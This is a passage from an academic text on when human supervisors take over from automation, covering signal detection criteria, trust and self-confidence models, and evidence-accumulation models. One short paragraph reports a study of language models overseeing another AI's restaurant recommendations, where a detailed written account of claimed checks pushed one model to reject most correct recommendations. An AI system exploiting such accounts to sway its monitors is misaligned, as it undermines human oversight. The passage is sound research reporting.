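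Stankovic and colleagues kept only the highest of each controller's three intervention ratings (for a new level, a new route, or both), which pushes the intervention score up and weakens the difference in ratings as evidence. The controllers were also rating how likely they were to act, so the ratings don't show what they would actually have done.

Stankovic and colleagues conclude that judging risk and deciding to intervene are separate processes, but a single process with two criteria could produce much the same pattern. Someone who calls a situation a conflict when it is more likely than not, but acts when the chance passes 5%, will often act on situations they have called safe. It is harder to explain in this way why vertical separation between the aircraft affected judgements of risk more than decisions to intervene. Only four of the fourteen controllers were sensitive to it when deciding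 whether to intervene. If controllers used the same evidence for both and only moved the criterion, the same cues ought to matter in both.

Loft and colleagues, in a 2009 study that Stankovic and colleagues review, suggest that controllers prefer to intervene when one aircraft is climbing through another's level because it keeps their own workload manageable. If they separate the two aircraft early, they don't have to keep checking them. In the formula, a needless intervention may then carry no penalty, or even save effort, in which case the best criterion is so low that the controller should intervene on almost any evidence. The controller is still weighing the consequences of intervening, including no longer having to watch the aircraft.

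### Compliance and reliance

In most studies of the criterion, operators have an alarm or some other warning as well as what they can observe themselves. Before the operator has checked anything else, a failure is more likely if the warning is sounding than if it is silent, so the operator needs a different criterion for each case.

The two criteria should be far apart for the alarm described earlier, which catches 19 jams in 20 but is false about seven times in ten. When it sounds, an ideal operator with a d' of 2 will seem jumpy, taking over on slight evidence and catching 98% of the failures but also interrupting half of the good attempts. When it is silent, the chance of failure is about 0.1%, and the same operator will seem complacent, taking over only on strong evidence. The operator then interrupts about 0.2% of good attempts and catches only 18% of the few failures that the alarm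 missed.

In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students sort items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning that was either on or off and whose validity differed between conditions. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warning was, but throughout the experiment they kept responding to warnings that had no validity. Meyer suggested that their trust might have two dimensions: compliance, which is acting when the warning is on, and reliance, which is not acting when it is off. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer developed the distinction further and grouped the influences on both into normative factors (such as the probabilities and payoffs in the formula), task factors and operator factors.

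Compliance doesn't always reveal what people think of an alarm. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) had 60 students operate a simulated mining drill by keeping the mouse inside a moving box, which earned 3 minerals a second. A cart in a hidden window sometimes turned red to show it was ready, and responding to it then earned 100 more. A tone sounded when the cart was supposedly ready. The tones for the four groups had the same sensitivity (d' = 2.32) but different criteria, ranging from one that caught 67% of ready carts with a 3% false alarm rate to one that caught 91% with a 15% rate.

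All the groups answered about 97% of the tones, with no reliable difference between them. Zuniga and colleagues conclude that the students responded to the tones without paying attention to how the automation behaved. But they also point out that students lost very little by checking the cart. If a look took two seconds, they lost 6 minerals, so looking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a red cart was above about 6%. On those numbers, checking after nearly every tone was the best policy. The experiment therefore can't show whether students ignored the tone's quality or had worked out that it didn't matter.

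### How far people move the criterion

Douer and Meyer designed their task so that they could calculate the best criteria and compare them with the ones participants used. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of items were defective. Defective items tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and a light, which was red if an automatic classifier had classified the item as defective and green if it had classified it as intact. The student then accepted or rejected the item. A right answer earned 1 point, rejecting a good item lost 1, and accepting a defective one lost 2. Douer and Meyer controlled how much the lengths overlapped to give half of the students a sensitivity (d') of 1 and the other half 2.3. Each student worked with a poor classifier (d' of 1) and a good one (d' of 2.3), for 100 trials each.

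The distance between a student's criteria under green and red lights shows how much weight they gave the classifier. A student who ignored the light would have a distance of 0. A second experiment, with 30 students whose sensitivity was 1, added a classifier that was as sensitive as the good one but had a very low criterion. It missed almost no defects but showed a red light for 65% of good items.

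| Student's d' | Classifier | Best distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | Good | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | Poor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | Good | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | Good, with many false alarms | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Students always moved the criterion in the right direction but usually not far enough, and they fell furthest short when the classifier was much better than they were. When their own sensitivity was 1 and they had the good classifier, they moved it about half as far as they should have. At those average criteria, they would have overruled a green light about 9% of the time, compared with about 1% for the ideal inspector. Their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, lower than the classifier's 2.3 alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. The 30 students in the second experiment showed the same shortfall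 with the same classifier.

With the classifier that gave many false alarms, the students complied about as much as they should have but relied on it too little. Its red light was right only about half of the time, and their criterion under red was −0.1, close to the best value of −0.4 (criteria are measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of item). Its green light was right 99% of the time, so they should have trusted it almost blindly, with a criterion of 4.6. Their criterion was 0.6, which would have led them to reject about one green item in seven. They also rated this classifier's ability at 3.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the equally sensitive one that matched their own payoffs. The false alarms seem to have lowered their opinion of the classifier in general, so they discounted its reliable green light along with its unreliable red one.

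Douer and Meyer attribute the shortfalls to students overestimating their own ability, an explanation that involves trust and self-confidence. But people also move the criterion too little when there is no automation to distrust. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes memory tests in which memory was of little or no use and one kind of error had serious consequences. The sensible course was to ignore any vague feeling of recognition and follow a simple rule that avoided the serious error. Participants still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, even with feedback after every trial, and they performed similarly when their own money was at risk. When the experimenters removed the study phase, so that there was nothing to remember, most participants still relied partly on information they knew was useless.

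If supervisors behave like this, the person with a poor camera view will take over because of a tilt that is almost no evidence of failure, instead of relying on the base rate.

People may also respond differently to payoffs and to base rates, which are interchangeable in the formula. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds and asked which had more. Sometimes a message told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct, and sometimes that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. An ideal observer would move the criterion equally far for both. Participants moved it less for the reward than for the probability, so they can't have been ideal in both cases. They were judging dots for at most a few points, so the result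 may not carry over to supervision. If it does, people will respond less than they should to how bad a failure would be, which is what distinguishes the glass jar from the plastic one in Korkmaz and Bıyık's kitchen.

Moving the criterion only halfway can be worse than never taking over. For example, a person might learn the job on the arm that fails on 2% of attempts and then supervise the arm that fails on 0.2%. Over 10,000 attempts, the best criterion gains 63 compared with never taking over. If the person keeps the old criterion, they lose 453, because they interrupt 737 good attempts. If they move it halfway, which is about as much as Douer and Meyer's students adjusted, they lose 17.

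Studies of people who can learn as they go are more encouraging. In a meta-analysis, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found that people complied with alarms more often when a larger share of the alarms were correct, and relied on silence more often when silence was more trustworthy. When the automation was worse, they checked its advice against other information more often. The simple formula, in which the operator either acts or doesn't, leaves out this third response.

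Schuler also ran an experiment in which people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task, with 25 people in each of five conditions. They used the feedback from each trial to adjust separately to alarms and to silence, and their behavior moved toward the strategy Schuler had calculated as optimal. He cautions that this strategy needs more testing. Feedback alone probably isn't enough, since Douer and Meyer's students also learned after every trial whether they had been right.

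Robot supervisors get less feedback than either group. They see the failure if they let the arm run and it jams, but when they take over, they usually don't learn whether the arm would have succeeded, so they have little chance to discover that their criterion is too low.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of another AI system's recommendations, so its results can't show where people put the criterion. The models judged 19 restaurant-choosing tasks in which the recommendation was either correct or broke one of the user's requirements, with or without a written account of the checks that the recommending system claimed to have made. They caught nearly every error whatever the account said. But as the account became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to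 96%. The two most advanced models hardly changed.

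## Taking over when self-confidence exceeds trust

Douer and Meyer's inspectors gave too little weight to a classifier that was better than they were, perhaps because they overestimated their own ability. In signal detection theory, this is a mistake in setting the criterion. Another line of research explains takeovers mainly by operators' opinions of the automation, called trust, and of their own manual control, called self-confidence. Operators take over when self-confidence exceeds trust by a wide enough margin.

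### A plant with two pumps and a heater

The first evidence for this account came from a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Neville Moray, reports four experiments with the plant. Lee and Moray published the main results in 1992 and 1994. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises the 1992 experiment, in which each operator did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial, and the ratings rose gently while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

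Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapted the work for cockpits, give its coefficients. Multiplied out, it reads:

trust(t) = 0.57 trust(t − 1) − 0.74 fault(t) + 0.30 fault(t − 1) + 0.062 performance(t) − 0.013 performance(t − 1)

Here t is the trial number, and each trial lasted six minutes. The fault variable runs from 1, when the pump was off by an average of 15%, to 4, when it was off by 35%. Performance is a percentage of the best the operator and plant could do together.

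A fault of size 4 that lasts for one trial lowers trust by 3.0 points immediately, and trust is still 0.5 points down in the next trial and 0.3 in the one after. If the fault persists, the loss grows to 3.5 points and then levels off at about 4.1. These figures leave out any drop in performance, which lowers trust further. Because trust stays lower after a fault ends, a takeover may partly be a response to a fault that engineers have already repaired. Past faults don't affect trust for long, though. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials to the equation didn't improve the fit.

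For the 1994 paper, Lee and Moray also asked about self-confidence and predicted how much each operator would use the automatic controllers:

automatic use(t) = φ × automatic use(t − 1) + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence)(t) + A₂ × individual bias + A₃ × random variation

The φ term represents persistence. If φ were 0.5, half of an operator's use of automation in one trial would carry over to the next, whatever the operator now thought of it. The bias term allows for people who like or dislike automation in general. In one of Lee's experiments, the fitted biases matched the operators' stated attitudes.

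According to Lee, equations of this kind explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. That is a lot for a model of individual choices, but trust and self-confidence don't account for all of it, because past use alone would easily predict the choices of an operator who chose automatic on the first morning and never touched the switch again.

In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at the controllers they trusted less. Trust therefore affects how likely operators are to see a fault, as well as what they do about it.

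### When the same fault leads to different choices

Several studies that Lee and See review suggest that reliance depends partly on how people compare the automation with themselves. In one, a navigation aid's mistakes reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The aid was equally bad in both cities, but drivers who knew the city had a good alternative in their own knowledge. In another, students handed over fewer tasks to automation than pilots did, and had more confidence in themselves and less in the automation.

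Operators can also misjudge the comparison when they and the automation are equally able. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) gave participants automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves. The true value gap was zero, so an overseer who judged it correctly would have had no reason to prefer manual control.

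Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, citing Muir and Moray's 1996 experiments and a 2000 study by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh of faults in time-critical tasks. This makes sense if operators can learn to correct for a constant error. For example, someone whose pump always delivers 20% too little can ask for 25% more. A learning algorithm that treats takeovers as measurements of how bad each action was could therefore misjudge the errors, because the operator may tolerate the larger one and take over in response to the smaller one.

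Trust may also collapse below some level of reliability. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh put that level at about 90%, but other studies put it at 70% or 60%, and Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust.

Time pressure weakens the link between opinion and action, because an operator may want to switch modes but not have enough time. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh proposed that automation should have the final authority in such cases. The automation would then determine when to switch, as it does in SafeDAgger. It wasn't obvious that people would accept automation with this authority, so Itoh, Inagaki and Moray had earlier collected trust ratings for it in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999).

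### How a preference builds up

The 1994 equation predicts an average over a whole trial. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models the individual switches between modes. It builds on decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference drifts as they consider their options and becomes a choice when it passes a threshold. The original theory covers one decision at a time. Gao and Lee linked successive decisions, so that each choice of mode affects what the operator sees next.

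The automation has a capability C_A and the operator has a manual capability C_M, both ranging from 0 to 1 in the examples below. Every step of the model follows the same sequence.

1. The operator updates a belief B about the capability of each mode. If they can see how that mode is performing, the belief moves towards the truth:

   B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁) × (C(n − 1) − B(n − 1))

   If they can't see it, the belief drifts back to what they thought at the start:

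   B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀) × (B_initial − B(n − 1))

2. Trust T follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence SC follows the belief about manual control:

   T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B_A(n) + noise

   SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n − 1) + s × B_M(n) + noise

3. The preference for automation is the difference, P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).

4. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual when P falls below −θ. An operator in manual mode switches back when P rises above θ. Between −θ and θ, they stay where they are.

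The parameter b₁ describes how clearly the interface shows what is going on. At each step, the belief moves half of the remaining distance to the truth if b₁ = 2, and a tenth if b₁ = 10. The parameter s determines how fast trust and self-confidence follow the beliefs.

The belief equation has two versions because people can see how well some automation performs only when they use it. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working while they ignore it, but nobody can tell how well a photocopier sorts pages without letting it sort some.

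### Two operators and one fault

Suppose Ruth and Karl each supervise a plant in automatic mode. Both plants have the same automation, with a capability of 0.8, and either operator could run the plant by hand with a capability of 0.7. Ruth knows this. Karl learned the job during a week when the manual controls were faulty, and he believes his manual capability is 0.5. He hasn't used the manual controls since, so he has had no chance to discover his mistake.

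Now the automation develops a fault, and its capability drops to 0.3 for four steps before someone repairs it. I take most of the settings from Gao and Lee (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27) and leave out the noise.

| | Automation's capability | Trust (both) | Ruth's preference | Ruth's mode | Karl's preference | Karl's mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Automatic | 0.30 | Automatic |
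| Second step of the fault | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.15 | Automatic | 0.05 | Automatic |
| Third step | 0.30 | 0.46 | −0.24 | Automatic | −0.04 | Automatic |
| Fourth step | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.31 | Manual | −0.11 | Automatic |
| Four steps after the repair | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.02 | Manual | 0.22 | Automatic |
| Long after the repair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Manual | 0.30 | Automatic |

Ruth takes over at the fourth step, and Karl never does. Long after the repair, they are watching identical automation and trust it equally, but Ruth is still running the plant by hand. Her preference is back to 0.10, the same as when she was content to leave the plant in automatic, but it would have to reach 0.27 for her to hand control back.

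During the fault, manual control was better by 0.4, so Karl should have taken over, as Ruth did. After the repair, manual control was worse by 0.1, so Ruth should have switched back to the automation, which Karl was using.

Because of the noise, Ruth's history delays her return to automatic but doesn't prevent it. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in both trust and self-confidence, her preference would be above 0.27 on about 15% of steps, so she would return before long. (Gao and Lee print 0.1 as the variance, but their threshold of 0.27 follows from their formula only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.) She would then rarely leave, because her preference would be below −0.27 on only about 1% of steps.

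She would wait much longer if she couldn't see the automation while running the plant by hand. With Gao and Lee's b₀ of 50, her belief would then drift back towards its starting point by a fiftieth of the distance at each step. Her trust would take 50 steps to climb to 0.63, whereas in the table it reaches 0.72 in four steps. Gao and Lee offer this difference in what operators can see as a reason why studies disagree. In Lee and Moray's plant, where operators had to use a pump's automatic controller to learn that it worked again, trust didn't fully recover after the pump improved. In some other studies, people went back to repaired automation without delay.

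### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had operated a simulated orange juice plant for three days. Faults affected either the automation or the manual controls, and grew as the trials went on. Half the participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise. The model explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee tuned several of the model's settings to fit the same data, so these figures show that it can reproduce this pattern but are not evidence that it would predict others.

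Changing one setting at a time sharply reduced the fit in the condition where the full model explained 79%. Without a switching threshold, simulated operators flipped back and forth within a trial, and the fit fell to 6%. With a threshold of 0.7, they stuck with their first choice, and the fit was 4%. Real participants usually spent either all or none of a trial in automatic mode, and the model reproduced this only with a moderate threshold.

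Slow changes in trust mattered much less. When trust jumped immediately to the current belief (s = 1), the fit was 77%. When the belief jumped immediately to the truth (b₁ = 1), it was 80%, slightly better than in the published model. Persistence in these data therefore seems to come mostly from reluctance to switch. The record of modes gives little evidence that operators' opinions changed slowly, but the ratings give more. Averaged over participants, the model's trust correlated with reported trust at between 0.73 and 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.86 in three of the conditions but 0.47 in the fourth, where one participant's self-confidence collapsed as soon as the fault began.

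People may plausibly be reluctant to switch because reconfiguring the plant takes effort. But Gao and Lee interpret θ as the amount of deliberation a decision needs, which rises when the decision is important, complex or risky. The two explanations differ when a lot is at stake, as it often is for people supervising robots. Effort should then matter less by comparison, so people should switch more readily, whereas a need for deliberation would make them slower. The pasteurisation data can't separate the two explanations, since nothing in the plant made some switches more important than others.

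### Calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. Too much trust (overtrust) leads to misuse, and too little (distrust) leads to disuse.

They add two properties that calibration doesn't capture, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a robot's success rate rises from 30% to 80% but a supervisor's trust rises only from 55% to 60%, that trust may be about right on average but has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust applies to the right part of the system and the right moment. A supervisor with high functional specificity might trust a robot to pick up a peg but not to insert it, and one with high temporal specificity would trust it less when the lighting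 gets worse.

In the plant experiments, operators' trust showed good functional specificity, meaning that a fault in one controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. An overseer who can make this distinction comes closer to judging individual actions, which would help a learning algorithm, than one who has a single opinion of the whole machine. This ability presumably depends on whether the system has visible parts. Operators could see that a steam pump was different from a feedstock pump, but a supervisor can't see such boundaries in a neural network that steers a robot arm.

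In the run with Ruth and Karl, calibrated trust did not lead to appropriate use, although Lee and See treat it as doing so. By the fourth step of the fault, Karl's trust was 0.39, reasonably close to the true 0.30, but he left the automation running because he had so little confidence in his own ability. Ruth ended up with exactly the right trust and self-confidence but stayed in manual. Better displays of the automation's capability would not have helped either of them, because Karl needed half an hour of practice on the manual controls and Ruth needed someone to ask why she was still in manual.

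### How trust moves from trial to trial

Yang and colleagues measured changes in trust much more finely than the plant experiments had. Seventy-five people saw 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

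Trust rose after the aid was right and fell after it was wrong, and the falls were larger. A sensible observer would show some of this asymmetry, which people often call a negativity bias. Suppose someone has seen the aid succeed nine times and fail once, and so puts its reliability at 90%. Another success raises the estimate to 10 out of 11, a gain of 0.9 points. Another failure lowers it to 9 out of 11, a loss of 8.2. For an aid that is right 70% of the time, a failure should still count for more than twice as much as a success. Yang's group had developed a model in which trust follows a beta distribution, which this kind of counting produces. Counting also explains why trust settles down over repeated use. After 90 successes and 10 failures, one more failure lowers the estimate by only 0.9 points.

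The other two findings are harder to justify. When the aid was wrong, trust fell further if the final answer was wrong too. This is outcome bias, in which people judge the same recommendation more harshly because things turned out badly. When the aid was right, trust rose more if the person had first got the answer wrong without it. When the aid was wrong, trust fell slightly more if the person had been right alone, though that difference was marginally significant. Yang and colleagues call this pattern a contrast effect.

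The apparent outcome bias may reflect doubts that participants already had about the advice. They decided for themselves whether to follow the aid, and those who rejected bad advice probably doubted it already, so learning that it was bad would have surprised them less. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers couldn't assign people to follow or reject the advice.

If the contrast effect is real, it complicates Gao and Lee's model, in which trust depends on the automation's performance and self-confidence depends on the operator's. In Yang's experiment, people's own performance on a trial affected their trust in the aid. Lee and See cite an analysis of the plant data that found trust and self-confidence to be independent, but that analysis compared ratings of whole controllers over long trials. The contrast effect might be too small to show up in those ratings.

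Outcome bias would make a robot supervisor's later takeovers depend partly on luck. If the arm tilts badly but the peg happens to go in, the supervisor's trust may barely change. If the same tilt causes a jam, the supervisor will be more willing to take over next time, even when the robot is moving well.

Lee and See report that, in several studies, some people's trust closely followed the automation's capability while other people's hardly changed. People who are generally disposed to trust aren't necessarily gullible. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but say this needs more investigation.

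Small initial differences in trust can also grow. Someone who is slightly more willing to trust the automation turns it on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone slightly less willing never turns it on and so has no experience to learn from. Data from one person might therefore be of little use to a learning algorithm in predicting when another person would take over the same robot.

Warnings have had similar effects in driving research. In Abe, Itoh and Tanaka's *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. The size of the effect may be different for takeover requests. But if false takeover requests work in the same way, a driver's response to a request will depend on how many of the earlier ones were necessary.

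### What happens to the value gap

Gao and Lee's rule has the same form as the value-threshold assumption. Their operator takes over when SC − T is greater than θ, much as a takeover in MILE becomes more likely than not when the perceived gap is greater than c. Both rules compare how well the person expects to do with how well they expect the machine to do, and both require a margin.

MILE compares action values, which belong to one state and one action, whereas Gao and Lee's model compares trust and self-confidence, which are running averages of how the automation and the operator have been doing. Suppose a robot arm that has succeeded all morning starts moving towards the edge of the table. In MILE, the supervisor can expect a bad move in this state. In Gao and Lee's model, trust stays high until the arm's record gets worse, so the supervisor does nothing. Their model is too crude for a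 supervisor who can see the edge of the table, but more believable for one who watches gauges and cannot judge single movements.

A supervisor's self-confidence can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. If they practise with the 3D mouse over the weekend, their self-confidence rises, and on Monday they may take over more often from a policy that hasn't changed. A learner that treats takeovers as a measure of its own actions would then rate those actions lower. Practice also makes the person's actions more valuable, so the true gap in value between their actions and the policy's widens too. But self-confidence can rise without any improvement in skill, and then the extra takeovers would be misleading.

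The models differ most in how operators hand control back. Equation 5.1 and the MILE formula describe how a takeover starts and have no separate rule for its end. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator who took over at a preference of −0.27 waits until it reaches 0.27 before letting go, so the automation has to become clearly better than the person. If the same is true of robot supervisors, the length of a takeover depends on their reluctance to switch as well as on how much help the robot needed. Methods such as Q-OIL, which give a bonus to every step that the person steers, would then reward some steps that the person steered only because they hadn't yet let go.

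### Do people do what their ratings suggest?

The main objection to this account is that stated trust is a rather poor guide to behaviour. Zuniga's students answered nearly every tone no matter how good the automation was. Lee and See describe a study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated ones. In the experiment on complacency, the people whose answers suggested they would watch the automation least closely caught the most failures.

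Lee and See reply that trust is an attitude, and that other factors also affect whether people act on it. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it, or decide that engaging it isn't worth the effort. Some operators deliberately let performance suffer for a while to learn how the system behaves. On this view, a weak correlation is unsurprising because trust is only one influence, and the correlation should be strongest where people have time and switching takes little effort.

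Some direct evidence links trust to delegation. In a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), people could hand over a pump in a simulated pasteurisation plant to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with automation.

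A second reply is based on the switching threshold. Between the fourth step of the fault and the end of the run, Ruth's trust rose from 0.39 to 0.80, but her behaviour didn't change. Correlating her ratings with her choices over that period would show no relationship, even though her trust was part of what made her take over. If operators switch at a threshold, trust should seem irrelevant most of the time and decisive at a few moments.

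That reply can be tested. Trust minus self-confidence should be clearly negative when people switch to manual and clearly positive when they switch back. If both kinds of switch happened at about the same difference, there would be no range in which people keep their current mode, and the persistence would need another explanation. Gao and Lee's fit doesn't settle this, because they compared the model with the time operators spent in each mode and with operators' average ratings, not with their ratings when they switched.

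## Taking over when evidence has built up over time

Signal detection theory assumes the person looks once and then decides, but someone watching an autopilot or a robot arm can also wait and look again. In accumulation models, each look adds evidence to a running total, and the person takes over when the total reaches a fixed amount, called the bound. This total concerns one possible failure and builds up over seconds, whereas in Gao and Lee's model the operator's opinion of the automation drifts over many minutes.

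### A test that adds up errors

The mathematics comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out in the 1940s how to test a hypothesis without fixing the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more probable the data so far would be if the system had failed than if it hadn't. The tester concludes that the system has failed if this ratio is high enough, and that it hasn't if the ratio is low enough. Otherwise, they take another observation.

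*Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty* (Gai, 1975) turned this into a model of a person who watches a display for failures, which Gai and Curry (1976) published in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*. The observer predicts what the display will show next. Gai represents this prediction with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a noisy, moving quantity from its past readings. The difference between the prediction and what appears is the residual. While the system works, the residuals average zero and earlier ones don't help predict the next, but a failure shifts their average.

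The observer then adds up the residuals. Wald's test needs a change here, because it assumes that the system has either been failing from the start or isn't failing at all. An hour of normal running would build up so much evidence of health that a new failure would take a long time to cancel it. Gai's observer therefore resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, an idea he took from work by Chien in 1972. For a failure that pushes the display upwards, the total after n observations is

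S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + e(n) − θ/2)

Here e(n) is the latest residual in standard deviations, and θ is the size of failure the observer is looking for. The observer reports a failure when S reaches the bound ln(A)/θ. The observer uses a second total in the same way to detect failures in the other direction.

If the observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, Wald's approximation gives A = 0.95/0.05 = 19. Gai adjusts this figure because resetting produces extra false alarms. With θ = 1, the bound is about 2.9. A failure that shifts the residuals by 1 adds an average of 0.5 to the total per observation, so the observer reports it after about six observations. A shift of 2 adds 1.5 each time, so the observer reports it after about two observations. A shift of 0.4 lowers the total by 0.1 each time, so the observer reports it only if noise happens to raise the total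 to the bound.

Gai tested the model on two graduate students from his laboratory. Each watched a bar jitter around a horizontal line. About four seconds into a trial, the bar's average position moved up or down, and the student pressed one of two buttons to report the direction. The move took a second, so that there was no sudden jump to notice. The table gives the average detection time in seconds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

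| Size of the shift | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.9 (10.0) | 17.0 (8.0) |
| 1 | 11.5 (4.5) | 7.5 (3.3) |
| 2 | 5.2 (1.5) | 4.2 (1.5) |
| 3 | 4.2 (1.3) | 3.1 (0.9) |

Size multiplied by time is between 10 and 13 for the first student and between 7 and 10 for the second. Gai found no reliable difference between the four sizes. This is roughly what should happen if people add up the error until it reaches a fixed amount.

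Gai had first tried a simpler idea, that the students pressed the button when the latest residual was large. He looked up the residual at the moment of each press, allowing for reaction time, and found nothing unusual about it. This is hard to explain with any rule in which the person reacts only to the current step.

Equation 5.1 and the MILE formula can explain why small faults take longer to catch, since each step has only a small chance of a takeover, but the spread of the times is also evidence against them. When a fault persists and each step is an independent draw, the standard deviation of the waiting time is about as large as its mean. The students' standard deviations were between 29% and 48% of their means. In a separate experiment, Gai also found that people who judged a series of related observations tended to repeat their last answer even when it was wrong, so their errors weren't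 independent from one observation to the next.

The test favoured the model because it used only two students, who knew some decision theory and knew that every trial contained exactly one failure. When Gai limited each trial to ten seconds, he got the best fit by letting the acceptable false-alarm rate rise as time ran out, which lowers the bound. A supervisor who expects a fault before the end of an attempt might likewise become readier to act as the end approaches.

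In *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing*, Gai and Curry extended the model to a cockpit with several instruments, treating the pilot's divided attention as extra noise in the filter. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research, that the two pilots in the experiment noticed larger instrument errors sooner, and glide slope indicator errors sooner than airspeed errors. Gai reports that the model fitted well there too.

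### A steady shortfall and a single slip

An overseer who adds up evidence over time can take over in the opposite cases from one who applies a value threshold at each moment. Suppose the value gap measures how much worse a robot arm's action is than what the person would have done. One arm has a gap of 0.1 every second. Another makes a single bad move with a gap of 0.4 and then works perfectly. An overseer who takes over when the gaps add up to 0.5 will take over from the first arm after five seconds and never from the second. An overseer who looks at each second separately and takes over when the gap exceeds 0.3 will take over from the second arm at its bad move and never from the first.

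| Second | Steady arm: gap | Steady arm: total | Slipping arm: gap | Slipping arm: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The overseer who adds up the gaps takes over from the steady arm after five seconds but never from the slipping arm. The overseer with the per-step threshold takes over from the slipping arm immediately but never from the steady arm.

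It makes sense to count past gaps because they are evidence about future ones, even though taking over now can't recover what the arm has already lost. If the arm has lagged for five seconds, it will probably go on lagging, while an arm that slipped and recovered may be fine. An overseer who reasons like this still cares about the value of leaving the robot in charge from now on, and the current action is only part of the evidence for that value.

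As it stands, the rule never lowers the total, so the slipping arm would stay at 0.4, and a tiny lapse an hour later would cause a takeover. Gai's subtraction prevents this. If the overseer subtracts 0.05 from the total each second, without letting it fall below zero, the steady arm lasts ten seconds before a takeover instead of five. The slip leaves a total of 0.35, which falls to zero after seven good seconds. A second slip after one good second would raise the total to 0.65 and cause a takeover, but a second slip after five good seconds would raise it to only 0.45. Q-OIL's simulated supervisors, who act when progress stalls, also have a memory, but one of fixed length.

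### Braking for the car ahead

Research on driving has produced similar models. In *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and 60 on driver models, and concluded that accumulation models were a promising way to simulate takeovers. (Gustav Markkula, a co-author, has developed such models.) Part of the review's case is that drivers respond to an emergency in much the same way whether they were already driving manually or had to take over first, although they respond later after automation.

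A simple model of this type is

dE/dt = k × u(t) − m + noise

where E is the accumulated evidence, u(t) is how urgent the situation looks at time t, k is how strongly the driver responds to urgency, and m is the amount of urgency that the driver ignores. The driver acts when E reaches the bound b.

Suppose that urgency is 1 divided by the time left before a collision, so that it doubles when the time left halves. A driver approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed and has T seconds at the start, which researchers call the time budget. Leaving out the noise, with k = 1 and m = 0, the driver acts at the time t for which

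b = ln(T/(T − t)), so t = T × (1 − e^(−b))

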